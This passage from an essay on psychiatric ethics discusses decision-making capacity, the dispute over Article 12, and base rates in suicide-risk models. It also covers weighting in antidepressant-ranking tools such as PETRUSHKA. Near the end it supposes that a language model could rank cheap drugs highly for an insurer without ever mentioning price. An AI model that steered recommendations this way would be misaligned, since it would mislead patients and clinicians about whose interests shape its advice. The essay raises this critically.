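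Capacity always concerns a particular decision, so a clinician can't assess it once and apply the result to every decision. This man may be unable to decide about the antipsychotic but able to decide about the AI scribe, a blood test or a visit from his brother. A week later he may be able to decide about the drug as well. Many clinicians also set a higher standard for capacity when more is at stake, a sliding scale that the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended in *Deciding for Others* (1989). Oddly, this means a patient might have the capacity to accept a drug but not to refuse it. Critics object that accepting and refusing are answers to the same question and so require the same abilities.

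### What a diagnosis or a risk score leaves open

In 1993 an English court heard the case of C, a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. He had a gangrenous foot, and a surgeon put his chance of surviving without an amputation at about 15%. C refused the operation. He also falsely believed that he had had a great career in medicine. The judge found that C had taken in, believed and weighed the information about his foot. The court barred the hospital from amputating without his consent, and C survived.

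In a 1995 study by Grisso and Appelbaum, about half of inpatients with schizophrenia and a quarter of those with depression did badly on at least one test of understanding, appreciation or reasoning. Schizophrenia is therefore a reason to check capacity, but a clinician who assumed incapacity from the diagnosis would be wrong about half the time.

A risk score is even less informative about capacity, because it contains no information about how the patient reached a decision. C's surgeon had in effect given him an 85% risk of death, and the same figure from a program would not have changed whether he had capacity. On the sliding scale, a high score can justify a more careful assessment. If it also counted as evidence of incapacity, patients would lose the right to refuse treatment because refusing was dangerous.

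### The dispute over Article 12

Some disability-rights advocates reject the practice of testing people's decision-making capacity and taking decisions away from those who fail. They rely on Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), which gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to provide the support they need to exercise it. Legal capacity is the standing to make legally recognised decisions, and on this view a person keeps it even if they lack some or all of Appelbaum and Grisso's four abilities.

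The UN committee that monitors the convention took this position in its General Comment No. 1 (2014). It told states to abolish substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides for the patient, and replace it with supported decision-making. A supporter might put the options in plainer words, come to appointments or help the patient tell others what they want. If nobody can establish what the patient wants after serious effort, the committee says others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the patient's best interests.

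Melvyn Freeman and colleagues replied in 2015 that this would leave some people in severe psychosis or mania without treatment, damaging their rights to health and even to life. Canada and Australia declared when they ratified the convention that they read it as allowing substitute decisions with safeguards. Many who defend such decisions want the surrogate to follow substituted judgement, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen if able.

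For an unconscious patient, the two positions are nearly the same, since interpreting someone's will and working out what they would have chosen require much the same evidence. They can lead to different decisions when a patient clearly refuses. The committee would support the man with psychosis in his refusal, while a surrogate using substituted judgement might authorise the drug because he has always been glad of it afterwards. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has proposed separating a person's will, meaning their lasting commitments, from their preference at the moment, and giving priority to the will when the two conflict. This is attractive if there is good evidence of the man's will. Without that evidence, a doctor can too easily assume that the man's will matches the doctor's own view.

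### Advance directives and preference predictors

The best evidence of what a patient would want is usually what they decided while well. In a psychiatric advance directive, a patient can state which drugs they would accept in a crisis, which hospital they prefer and who should look after their dog. They can also ask their doctors to treat them over their later objections, which is called a Ulysses contract. In a French trial that Aurélie Tinland and colleagues published in 2022, peer workers who had themselves recovered from mental illness helped patients write directives. Over the following year, 27% of these patients had a compulsory admission, compared with 40% of patients receiving usual care. But few patients write a directive without help, and no directive can cover every choice.

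When there is no directive, doctors usually ask the family. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that surrogates correctly predicted what patients wanted in 68% of cases, mostly in hypothetical scenarios. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed supplementing surrogates' judgement with a patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask many people which treatments they would want in various conditions, and record characteristics such as age, sex and religion. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would choose. The predictor might also spare relatives some of the distress of guessing.

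The predictor would base its prediction for a 70-year-old Catholic woman on what such women typically prefer, and many people would resent being treated this way. Nathaniel Sharadin objected in 2018 that it relies on bare statistics, which provide no information about this particular woman. Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tried to meet this kind of objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They proposed training an LLM on the patient's own writing, such as emails and social media posts, and on records of her past treatment decisions.

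A patient may never have agreed to let anyone use her emails to predict her medical choices, and a model that imitates her style may still get those choices wrong. Researchers could test its accuracy against what people say they would want, but that may differ from what they want once they are ill. In psychiatry, the data may also give conflicting pictures of the same person. Someone with bipolar disorder may have written thousands of cheerful messages while manic and hardly any while depressed, and a developer would have to decide which messages express that person's will.

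A directive should take precedence over a prediction wherever it covers the choice, because it is a decision the patient has made, and even a correct prediction is only evidence of what she would decide. A predictor could reasonably help the family of an unconscious patient. It would be much harder to defend a doctor who used one to overrule a patient who is awake and refusing, because the doctor would be preferring a program's estimate of her wishes to her own words.

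### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Suicide-risk models predict what patients will do rather than what they want. Suicide is rare even among psychiatric patients, so a larger share of their flags will be false than with an equally accurate screening tool for bipolar disorder.

Suppose that 0.5% of patients will attempt suicide within the period a model covers. The model has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 80% of those who will make an attempt, and a specificity of 90%, so it correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged patient is a true case:

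(0.80 × 0.005) / (0.80 × 0.005 + 0.10 × 0.995) = 0.039

Among 10,000 patients, 50 will attempt suicide, and the model flags 40 of them. It also flags 10% of the other 9,950, which is 995 people. Only 40 of the 1,035 flagged patients, about 4%, will attempt suicide. A flag is still informative, because it raises a patient's estimated risk from 0.5% to nearly 4%. At the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 99.6% for half of all flags to be correct.

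The same arithmetic applies to real models. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In the cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients, about 6% of those flagged for suicide died by suicide, and 17% of those flagged for self-harm later came to hospital for it. The models also missed more than half of the people who later had either outcome. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

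A clinic can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but it will miss more cases. In *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues (2020) estimated the alert workload for the mental health services of Kaiser Permanente Northern California. Flagging the top 5% of scores would produce about 162 alerts on a typical day. These would catch 41% of attempts within 90 days, and 6.4% of the alerts would be correct. Flagging only the top 1% would reduce the number of alerts to 14 a day.

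How much a false alarm matters depends on what follows it. Suppose a risk score flags 26 patients and one of them is in danger. Asking all 26 about suicidal thoughts takes a few minutes of the other 25 patients' time, while detaining all 26 deprives those 25 of their liberty.

### The Vanderbilt trial

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee tested the milder response in a randomised trial in neurology clinics (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*). Some patients in these clinics have conditions, such as Huntington's disease, that raise the risk of suicide. When a patient checked in, a model used diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographic data to estimate the probability of a suicide attempt within 30 days. Of 7,732 visits, the trial included the 596 with an estimate of 2% or more, made by 561 patients.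 An alert popped up on the clinician's screen for about half of these visits, while the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel for the rest.

Clinicians decided to screen the patient in 42% of visits with the pop-up (121 of 289) and 4% with the passive display (12 of 307). Recording that decision took only a click, and the notes documented an assessment after just 63 of the 121 decisions in the pop-up group. Assessments were therefore documented in 22% of all pop-up visits, compared with 8% of visits by similar patients a year earlier. The trial had no group without an alert and was too small to show whether screening prevented suicide attempts.

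None of the patients consented to take part. The researchers asked the hospital's ethics board for a waiver because asking for consent would have raised the subject of suicide, and might itself have led clinicians to ask about it in both groups. The board agreed. This is a good reason for not asking beforehand, but it did not rule out telling patients afterwards that a computer had rated their risk of suicide.

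The trial's published averages also allow a rough check on the model's probabilities. The mean predicted risk was 3.4% among the 267 patients in the pop-up group and 3.3% among the 294 in the passive group, which implies this many attempts within 30 days:

267 × 0.034 + 294 × 0.033 ≈ 19

The researchers found no documented attempts. The figure of 19 is a calculation from their averages, not a result they report. If the probabilities were accurate and the records complete, the chance of finding none would be less than one in 100 million.

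Part of the explanation is probably poor calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about three in every 100 patients given a 3% risk attempt suicide. The team had earlier run the same model on emergency, surgical and inpatient visits without showing anyone its predictions. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, report that in settings without universal screening, 29 of 6,517 predictions of 2% or more preceded an attempt. That is 0.45%, less than a quarter of the lowest risk the model had assigned in that group. At the same rate, the 561 neurology patients would have made about 2.5 attempts, and finding none would be unremarkable (a probability of about 8%). Neurology clinics are a different setting, so 2.5 is only a rough estimate.

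Incomplete records may explain some of the gap too. Vanderbilt might have no record of an attempt if the patient was treated at another hospital or told nobody. The records also show no suicidal thoughts in the 561 patients during those 30 days. In the silent test, about 4% of the highest-scoring patients in settings without universal screening had suicidal thoughts on record within a month. Either the neurology patients were at much lower risk or their records missed a lot. Prevention can't be the main reason for the gap, because the model's scores implied about ten attempts in the passive group, where clinicians screened almost no one.

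The model may still be useful for deciding whom to ask first, since that depends only on the order of the scores. But a doctor who told one of these patients that she had a 3.4% chance of attempting suicide within a month would probably be greatly overstating her risk, as would a hospital that gave the number to a court.

### Guidance on suicide-risk tools

NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025) calls it "unacceptable" to rate patients as being at low, medium or high risk of suicide. It repeats guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) that clinicians should not use risk tools or categories to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment or goes home. Instead, clinician and patient should work out together what makes the patient more or less safe and write a plan for when things get worse.

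NHS England supports this by reporting that 80% of people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services were rated as low or no risk at their last contact. A low rating is therefore no reason to relax, but the figure does not show that the ratings were worthless, because that depends on how many patients received each one. If 98% of all patients were rated as low or no risk, the remaining 2% would account for a fifth of the deaths, and their risk would be about twelve times as high as everyone else's.

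In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about statistical models. They point out that the evidence review behind the NICE rules included only two studies, and that services with limited resources have to judge risk somehow. Of the 167 models they found, researchers had tested only 14 on new patients, and five of those predicted well. Researchers had checked calibration for only 15 of the 167 when developing them. People on both sides have a stake in the debate. Seena Fazel and Thomas Fanshawe, who co-wrote the paper, helped to develop OxMIS, one of the five models that predicted well. Keith Hawton and Nav Kapur, who co-wrote the paper by Spittal and colleagues, did research that underlies the NHS guidance.

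A project in Catalonia gives prediction a smaller role. *Risk Alert System to Facilitate Universal Suicide Risk Screening in Emergency Care* (López-Fernández, Rodríguez Valderas and colleagues, 2026) describes a suicide-risk alert being developed for people who come to emergency departments for other reasons. The alert would only prompt staff to ask a short set of standard questions, and clinicians and patients would decide what to do next. The team is developing its models on nearly three million past visits and expects to publish its main results in spring 2027, but the project will not test whether the alert helps patients.

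### Detaining one person on a group's probability

In many countries, the law allows compulsory admission of people with a mental disorder who endanger themselves or others, even if they have decision-making capacity. Judgements of risk therefore strongly influence who is admitted, and a program that calculates a risk score might seem to make them more objective.

Suppose a model flags a woman who has just come to hospital after self-harm, and 17% of the patients it flags harm themselves again. If the hospital detained every flagged patient, then for every 17 who would have harmed themselves again, it would detain 83 who would not have. The score doesn't show which group she belongs to. Critics conclude that detaining her because of what similar patients have done would be unjust.

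A standard example from the philosophy of law suggests that even a much better model would not remove the injustice. Ninety of the hundred prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which ten stood aside. Any prisoner picked at random is 90% likely to be guilty, but few people would convict him on that basis. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that a conviction needs individualised evidence, which is connected to what this particular person did, such as blood on his sleeve. The equivalent for the woman might be goodbye letters she has written to her children. The letters are connected to her own intentions, whereas her score mostly reflects what happened to other patients.

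The usual reply is that clinicians also rely on probabilities. A psychiatrist alarmed by the letters is drawing on what tends to happen when people write such letters, and the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that evidence about individuals always depends on generalisations. Detention, unlike punishment, concerns something that has not happened yet, so nobody could be certain of it. If every method is probabilistic, the reply continues, hospitals should use the most accurate one. Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice*, describe clinicians as generally quite poor at predicting who will attempt suicide.

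Patients' answers to a few questions can predict suicide attempts better than a model. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022) compared the Vanderbilt model with a short set of questions, usually asked by a nurse, across 120,398 visits. For attempts within 30 days, a calculation based on the patients' answers had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.73 for the model. Combining the two raised the AUC to as much as 0.89. The study did not test psychiatrists' overall impressions, so clinicians' unaided judgement may still be worse than the model.

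Stephen Hart and colleagues also criticized group probabilities on statistical grounds in 2007, arguing that the margin of error around one person's risk of violence is so wide that the estimate is almost meaningless. The statisticians Peter Imrey and Philip Dawid rejected their calculation in 2015 because it treated the person as a sample of one. A risk of 17% already reflects the uncertainty about what this woman will do.

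Schauer's reply shows that probabilities can have a place in decisions about detention, but not all probabilistic evidence is equally good. The woman can answer evidence about herself, for instance by saying that she wrote the letters a year ago and has since torn them up. She has no such answer to the fact that 17% of flagged patients harm themselves again. The score also does not show whether detention would make her safer, or whether home visits from a crisis team would work as well. A score is therefore a reasonable ground for talking to her, but any case for detention should rest on what the clinician learns from her and from people who know her.

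Using scores to detain people would also make that conversation less informative. Bentley and colleagues list concern about involuntary hospitalisation among the reasons patients hide suicidal thoughts, and more patients would hide them if they learned that a flag often led to detention.

### Predicting compulsion itself

Other models predict violence on the ward, or the coercive measures that staff take. *Advancing Psychiatric Safety With the Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events* (Dolatabadi, Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built at a psychiatric hospital in Ontario to predict violence, self-harm and similar incidents within the next 24 hours. On data from 2024, it had an AUC of 0.81, against 0.61 for the ward's standard checklist, although the checklist covers only aggression. The model correctly predicted 38% of incidents involving White patients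 but only 16% of those involving Black patients, for whom its AUC was 0.69. The test included 73 Black patients, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Mechanical restraint (strapping a patient down) is rarer than such incidents. Danielsen, Fenger and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting mechanical restraint of psychiatric inpatients by applying machine learning*, studied 8,869 admissions to Danish wards, in which staff restrained 100 patients between one hour and three days after arrival. The model identified 56% of these cases at a specificity of 94%. By the same arithmetic as for suicide, that means about 56 correct flags and 526 false ones, or roughly one correct flag in ten. *Functional, Contextual, and Interventional Drivers of Formal Coercion* (2026) points out that earlier models of coercion left out the purpose or cause of patients' behaviour. If a man shouts because nobody will let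 him phone his daughter, staff can help by letting him call, but a model without that information can record only the shouting.

Compulsory admission is easier to predict. *Predicting involuntary admission following inpatient psychiatric treatment using machine learning* (Perfalk, Damgaard and colleagues, 2024) used about 50,000 discharges of voluntary patients in Denmark, of which roughly 3% were followed by a compulsory admission within 180 days. When the model flagged the 5% of discharges with the highest scores, 36% of the flags were correct. These correct flags covered 39% of all discharges that were followed by a compulsory admission.

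These predictions need careful reading, because a model trained on past decisions by staff and officials predicts whom they are likely to restrain or detain, which may differ from who needs it. *Electronic Health Record-Integrated Legal Documentation to Measure Involuntary Mental Health Detention* found that both clinical need and social vulnerability predicted the detention of children, and that a measure of neighbourhood vulnerability was among the strongest indicators. If staff treated a high score as a reason to detain, children from poor areas could be detained partly because officials had detained their neighbours. Each new detention would then enter the data for the next version of the model.

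Perfalk and colleagues propose using their flags for prevention, by offering patients closer outpatient care or help with a crisis plan or advance statement. The first correct flag typically came 70 days before the admission, which leaves time to write either document. About two in three flagged patients would not have faced compulsory admission in those six months anyway, but writing a plan would take them only an hour or two, and they would have it in their own words if they later became too ill to decide.

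## Whose values a treatment recommendation contains

A patient who writes a crisis plan decides which harms to risk. A program that ranks antidepressants contains a similar decision, because the drug most likely to relieve depression may also be most likely to cause sexual problems. The program needs a rule for how much each outcome counts, which may come from the developer, the clinician or the patient.

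### From predictions to a ranking

Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026) invented a patient called Emma for an experiment with doctors, described in *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*. Emma is a middle-aged professional with moderate to severe depression who is very worried about sexual dysfunction and weight gain. They also made up plausible predictions for her on five drugs, based on the literature and expert opinion. The table restates each side effect as the chance of avoiding it, so a higher figure is always better.

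| Drug | Remission | No sexual dysfunction | No weight gain | No fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escitalopram | 42% | 83% | 97% | 94% |
| Sertraline | 46% | 75% | 95% | 89% |
| Bupropion | 39% | 95% | 98.8% | 97% |
| Venlafaxine | 44% | 90% | 93.5% | 92% |
| Mirtazapine | 41% | 97% | 50% | 65% |

Sertraline gives Emma the best chance of remission, meaning her symptoms almost disappear, and bupropion gives her the worst. Among 100 patients like her, 7 more would reach remission on sertraline than on bupropion, and 20 more would have sexual problems. Two psychiatrists could accept every number in the table and still recommend different drugs. *Owning Decisions* describes the same problem in decision support generally, where a system can get all the facts right and still evaluate them differently from the person using it.

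A program can turn the table into a ranking with a weighted average. It multiplies each value by the weight of that outcome, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights:

score of a drug = Σ (weight × value) / Σ weights

Suppose that only remission and sexual dysfunction count, and that remission carries a share *w* of the weight. The scores are then:

sertraline: 46*w* + 75(1 − *w*)

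bupropion: 39*w* + 95(1 − *w*)

The program recommends sertraline if 7*w* is greater than 20(1 − *w*), which means that *w*, the weight on remission, has to exceed 20/27, or about 74%. With the same predictions, it recommends bupropion if remission has 70% of the weight and sertraline if it has 80%.

The choice of outcomes matters as much as the weights. If the program ranks all five drugs on these two outcomes, mirtazapine beats bupropion however the two are weighted, and it comes first until remission carries 70% of the weight. But Emma has a 50% chance of gaining weight on mirtazapine. When all four outcomes count equally, bupropion comes first and mirtazapine last. A developer who left weight gain out of the score could therefore steer Emma towards the drug most likely to cause it, even though it is one of the two things she fears most.

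The recommendation also depends on how the outcomes are scaled. Kleinerman and colleagues' system normalises the predictions before weighting them. A common method gives the best drug 1 and the worst drug 0 on each outcome. If a program compared only sertraline and bupropion with this method, the 7-point gap in remission would count as much as the 20-point gap in sexual dysfunction, and the threshold for the weight on remission would fall from 74% to 50%. A psychiatrist who set that weight at 60% would get a different drug because of a programming choice she might never see.

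The threshold at which diagnostic software flags a patient also contains a value judgement. If missing a case of bipolar disorder is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to flag anyone whose probability of having it is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is only three times as bad, the threshold should be 25%. Birch, Creel and colleagues object to building such thresholds into the software, because patients differ in how they feel about the two kinds of error (*Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, 2022).

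### McDougall's argument and the replies

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall raised the problem in 2019, using the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments by disease-free survival. *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020) describes how the system used the patient's record and the medical literature to sort treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). Ranking by disease-free survival is wrong for patients with advanced cancer who would rather be comfortable than live as long as possible.

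McDougall objected that the ranking depended on a value the patient had not chosen, and that the system did nothing to make doctor or patient notice that values were involved, so they might think the computer had worked out the right answer. McDougall thought it was too late for patients to bring in their values once the list appeared, because they would only be reacting to somebody else's ranking. McDougall proposed "value-flexible" AI, which would rank treatments by each patient's own goals. The psychiatrist who treated the teacher did something similar without a computer when she waited to hear what mattered to him before recommending anything.

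In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci disagreed, arguing that machine learning is well suited to taking account of patients' differing preferences, and better placed to do so than overworked oncologists. This comes close to conceding McDougall's point, since McDougall wanted developers to build systems that do this. McDougall replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019), denying having made an apocalyptic argument and repeating that such systems bring opportunities as well as risks.

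Di Nucci makes a better objection by separating advice from decisions. On this view, respect for autonomy requires doctors to involve patients in the decision, but not in producing the evidence behind it. That is right about predictions, because Emma's wishes don't affect how often sertraline causes sexual dysfunction. It is less convincing about rankings, because they already contain a view about what she should give up. In a later chapter, Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela come closer to this position. They accept that Watson produced its own prioritised list, so its influence on the doctor's recommendation could range from very little to full control.

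Di Nucci also points out that doctors have always framed choices for patients, and asks why it should be worse when software does it. It may be no worse for a single patient. But a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can find another doctor, while a weight set by a developer applies in every clinic that uses the program.

Finally, Di Nucci worries that including the patient's point of view would make the advice opaque and "not purely medical". Ranking by disease-free survival isn't purely medical either, since it assumes the patient wants survival most. Opacity is the more serious worry. A doctor who sees only the final list can't tell whether a drug came last because it rarely works or because the patient dislikes its side effects. A program can avoid this by displaying the predictions separately from the weights.

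Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest testing such systems by measuring value-congruence, which is how well the option a patient ends up with fits what the patient says is important. Researchers use this measure to study patient decision aids. If a ranking pushed patients towards someone else's priorities, value-congruence should fall.

### How PETRUSHKA ranks antidepressants

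PETRUSHKA, a web tool developed at the University of Oxford, partly does what McDougall proposed. Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*. They used individual data from about 40,000 participants in 130 randomised trials, covering 16 antidepressants, and the primary care records of 187,757 patients in England who were taking fluoxetine (Prozac).

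For each new patient, the tool predicts how severe the depression would be after eight weeks on fluoxetine, using information such as age, past treatment and other illnesses. It then adjusts that figure for each of the other drugs, based on the trials:

predicted severity on drug X = predicted severity on fluoxetine + difference between X and fluoxetine

It uses a similar method, again starting from fluoxetine, to estimate the chance that the patient will stop taking each drug. To estimate the chances of 30 side effects, it starts from paroxetine, which had the most participants in the trial data.

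The method makes the predictions less personal than they may appear. The figure for fluoxetine is part of the sum for every drug, so only the differences between drugs can affect which one ranks best on symptoms. Those differences vary with a small set of characteristics, including age, sex and initial symptoms. For discontinuation and side effects, the researchers calculated one average odds ratio per drug and applied it to everybody. A patient's characteristics therefore change how likely she is to feel sick, but the order of the drugs from most to least nauseating is the same for all patients. Her individual risk still has some influence on the total score, because the gaps between drugs are larger for a side effect she is likely to get.

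The tool gives each drug a score from 0 to 1. In this first version, efficacy, discontinuation and side effects each count for a third of the score. During the consultation, the clinician can exclude drugs that don't suit the patient's medical history. The patient can then say which side effects they most want to avoid, although this step is optional. The screen shows the three drugs with the highest scores, with dots for how strongly the tool recommends each one and the predicted chances of five side effects. It shows a drug's name only after it has been selected. The process takes three minutes, according to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes*.

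### How far patients can move the ranking

Patients' answers only redistribute the third of the weight assigned to side effects. Someone who dreads weight gain can make it count for more and nausea for less. But a man who is about to lose his job and would accept almost any side effect for a better chance of recovery can't enter that preference, because efficacy counts for a third whatever he answers. Side effects contribute at most 0.33 to a drug's score, so his answers can't change any drug's score by more than that, though this could still be enough to reorder drugs with similar scores.

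The original plan, described in *Personalise antidepressant treatment for unipolar depression* (Tomlinson, Furukawa and colleagues, 2019), gave patients more influence. It was to include preferences about efficacy as well as side effects, and to let patients and clinicians enter a specific drug they preferred.

Equal thirds are a value judgement too, though they may look neutral. They also give side effects more than a third of the influence, because side effects often lead patients to stop a drug. A drug that causes severe nausea loses points for the nausea and again for the patients who stop taking it. Ostinelli and colleagues acknowledge that they left out emotional blunting, which matters to many patients. The tool also doesn't include psychotherapy as an option, because it is meant for patients who have already agreed with their clinician to start an antidepressant.

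A weighted score is also poorly suited to absolute refusals. The teacher whose earlier antidepressant ended his sex life might not accept that risk again however well the drug worked, but in a weighted sum, a high enough efficacy score can outweigh the risk. He would need to turn down the drug when he saw the three options, or ask the psychiatrist beforehand to exclude it.

### The PETRUSHKA trial

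The Oxford team tested the tool in 540 adults with depression at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK, randomising 271 to the tool and 269 to usual care. Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues reported the results in *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (*JAMA*, March 2026). The main analysis included 493 patients. By eight weeks, 17% of the PETRUSHKA group (41 of 241) had stopped taking the drug they were first prescribed, compared with 27% of the usual-care group (69 of 252). Fewer patients in the PETRUSHKA group stopped because of side effects (9% against 16%).

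These results are good, but the trial team's lay summary overstates them. The PETRUSHKA trial's *End of Trial Report* (2026) describes patients in the PETRUSHKA group as about 40% more likely to continue. They were about 40% less likely to stop, which made them about 14% more likely to continue (83%, against 73% in usual care).

The evidence that patients felt better is weaker. Symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups at eight weeks. At 24 weeks, patients in the PETRUSHKA group averaged 7.1 on the PHQ-9, a 27-point depression questionnaire, compared with 9.2 in usual care, and reported less anxiety. But the depression figures come from 129 patients in each group, fewer than half of those randomised. If patients in the PETRUSHKA group who were doing badly were more likely to drop out, that group's average would look better than it should.

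The patients also knew which group they were in, which could have influenced how they rated themselves. Assessors who did not know the patients' groups found no significant difference in symptoms at eight or 24 weeks, according to Psychiatric News' *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026). Cipriani and colleagues warn that the missing data and the lack of double blinding limit the validity of their results.

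The trial included too few psychiatrists' patients to show whether the PETRUSHKA tool helps, harms or makes no difference in psychiatric clinics. In primary care, 36 of 226 patients in the PETRUSHKA group stopped their first drug, compared with 66 of 234 in usual care, according to Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026). There was no significant difference among patients treated by psychiatrists, and the researchers suggest that psychiatrists may already be good at matching drugs to patients. But subtracting the primary care figures from the totals leaves only 33 patients. Of these, 5 of 15 stopped their first drug with the tool and 3 of 18 without it.

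### Preferences, predictions or just different drugs

The trial also can't show why fewer patients stopped. Patients in the PETRUSHKA group received a ranking based on predictions and could say which side effects they wanted to avoid. Doctors in the other group prescribed on clinical judgement alone, according to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Choosing the right antidepressant for people with unipolar depression* (2022). The predictions may have led to better drug choices, or patients may have been more willing to persevere with a drug because someone had asked what they cared about and let them choose.

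The two groups also took very different drugs. Psychiatric News reports that 81% of the PETRUSHKA group received mirtazapine, escitalopram or vortioxetine, while 52% of the usual-care group received sertraline. If the average patient finds those three drugs easier to stay on, a printed card recommending them might have worked as well, without individual predictions or preferences.

A factorial trial could separate the first two explanations by comparing four groups: one whose doctors ask about side effects, one whose doctors see predictions, one that gets both and one that gets neither. In HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani, who led the PETRUSHKA trial, agreed that separating them would take a factorial design and a much larger sample. To test the third explanation, researchers could compare the tool with a fixed list based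 on average trial results.

Such a list might also have allowed the team to blind the trial. A placebo version of the tool could have recommended drugs that do well on average, which is hardly worse than usual care. The team argued that a placebo version would have had to make random recommendations, which could have harmed patients. The psychiatrist David Gratzer quotes this argument in a commentary that otherwise admires the study (Gratzer, 2026). Cipriani told HCPLive that the next trial will be double-blind.

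Gregory Simon, a psychiatrist at Kaiser Permanente in Washington State, claimed in the title of his editorial accompanying the trial that patient preferences beat biomarkers. He described earlier attempts to personalise depression treatment as "decades of disappointment", because clinical subtypes, genetic tests and brain imaging had all failed to reliably predict who would respond to which drug. He expects patients to benefit sooner from personalisation based on likely effectiveness and side effects, and concludes that following patients' preferences seems to help them and adds little risk, expense or delay.

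The title goes further than the evidence, since the trial didn't test biomarkers and can't isolate the effect of preferences. The practical advice is still sound. Asking about side effects takes a few minutes, and doctors owe it to patients to ask even if it has no effect on how long they take the tablets. The trial doesn't resolve McDougall's concern, because none of the outcomes in its registry entry measures how well the treatment fits the patient's values. A patient may stay on a drug for eight weeks even if another would fit their priorities better.

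### Sliders for the doctor

Kleinerman and colleagues used Emma and two other invented patients to test who should control the weights. Thirteen psychiatrists and nine primary care doctors completed the online study in 2022. For each patient, the doctors chose an antidepressant unaided, then used one of three versions of a decision-support system and chose again. One version showed only the predicted probabilities. Another ranked the drugs with weights that three senior psychiatrists had agreed on for that patient. The third let the doctors set the weights with sliders and updated the ranking as the sliders moved.

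Doctors changed their first choice in 33.3% of cases with the sliders, 26.3% with the probabilities alone and 15.8% with the experts' weights. They also rated the sliders most useful, at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the experts' weights and 3.3 for the probabilities. One participant objected to the experts' ranking because weighing outcomes is "precisely the clinical work that psychiatrists should be doing." A primary care doctor preferred the ranking because it "felt like magic", and saw little point in an AI system that left the weighting to the physician.

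The differences between the percentages depend on a few doctors. Some doctors made no first choice, and the figures correspond to about 6 changes in 18 cases, 5 in 19 and 3 in 19. If two or three doctors had acted differently, the order could have reversed. The study also had no standard for judging whether a changed choice was a better one. It supports the modest conclusion that doctors like to control the weights. Trials such as AID-ME, which tested a related tool, are needed to find out whether such a system helps real patients.

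No patients took part in setting the sliders. Each doctor used a written description of Emma's worries to decide how much those worries should count. This method replaces the developer's values with the doctor's, which helps Emma only if the doctor has understood her. One participant said that experts' weights "are no substitute for engaging patients in their own care", and the same is true of a doctor's weights. Emma and her psychiatrist could easily set the sliders together and see that sertraline overtakes bupropion only when recovery matters far more to her than sex.

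They would need to look at the predictions while they did so, because what people want often depends on what is possible. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* gives the example of Alice, a cancer patient who prefers a longer life to comfort because she wants to see her granddaughter born. If chemotherapy is unlikely to keep her alive until the birth, she loses her reason for accepting it. A program that had recorded "longer life" as her preference would still recommend chemotherapy. Emma might likewise put nearly all the weight on recovery until she learns that her chance of it is only seven percentage points higher with the best drug than with the worst.

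### Language models and hidden weights

A psychiatrist who asks an LLM for the best antidepressant gets an answer without any controls for weighting different outcomes. The model still favours some outcomes over others, partly because people rated or corrected its answers during training. Isaac Kohane, who studies medical AI at Harvard, regards this human feedback as a deeper ethical turning point than biased data, because it teaches a system whose perspective to put first. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025) reports his concern that medical AI may amplify the values of physicians, hospital administrators or insurers. An insurer, for example, has an interest in a model that ranks cheap drugs highly, and a model could do this without ever mentioning price.

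A psychiatrist can roughly check whether a model's recommendation depends on the patient's preferences by describing the same patient twice, once as someone who fears weight gain and once as someone who will accept it for a better chance of recovery. If the model recommends mirtazapine both times, the recommendation probably doesn't reflect what the patient wants. If the recommendation changes, the psychiatrist still doesn't know how much each outcome influenced it, so she should ask for the estimated chances of benefit and harm, check them against a reliable source and discuss the trade-off with the patient.

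## How recommendations change clinicians' decisions

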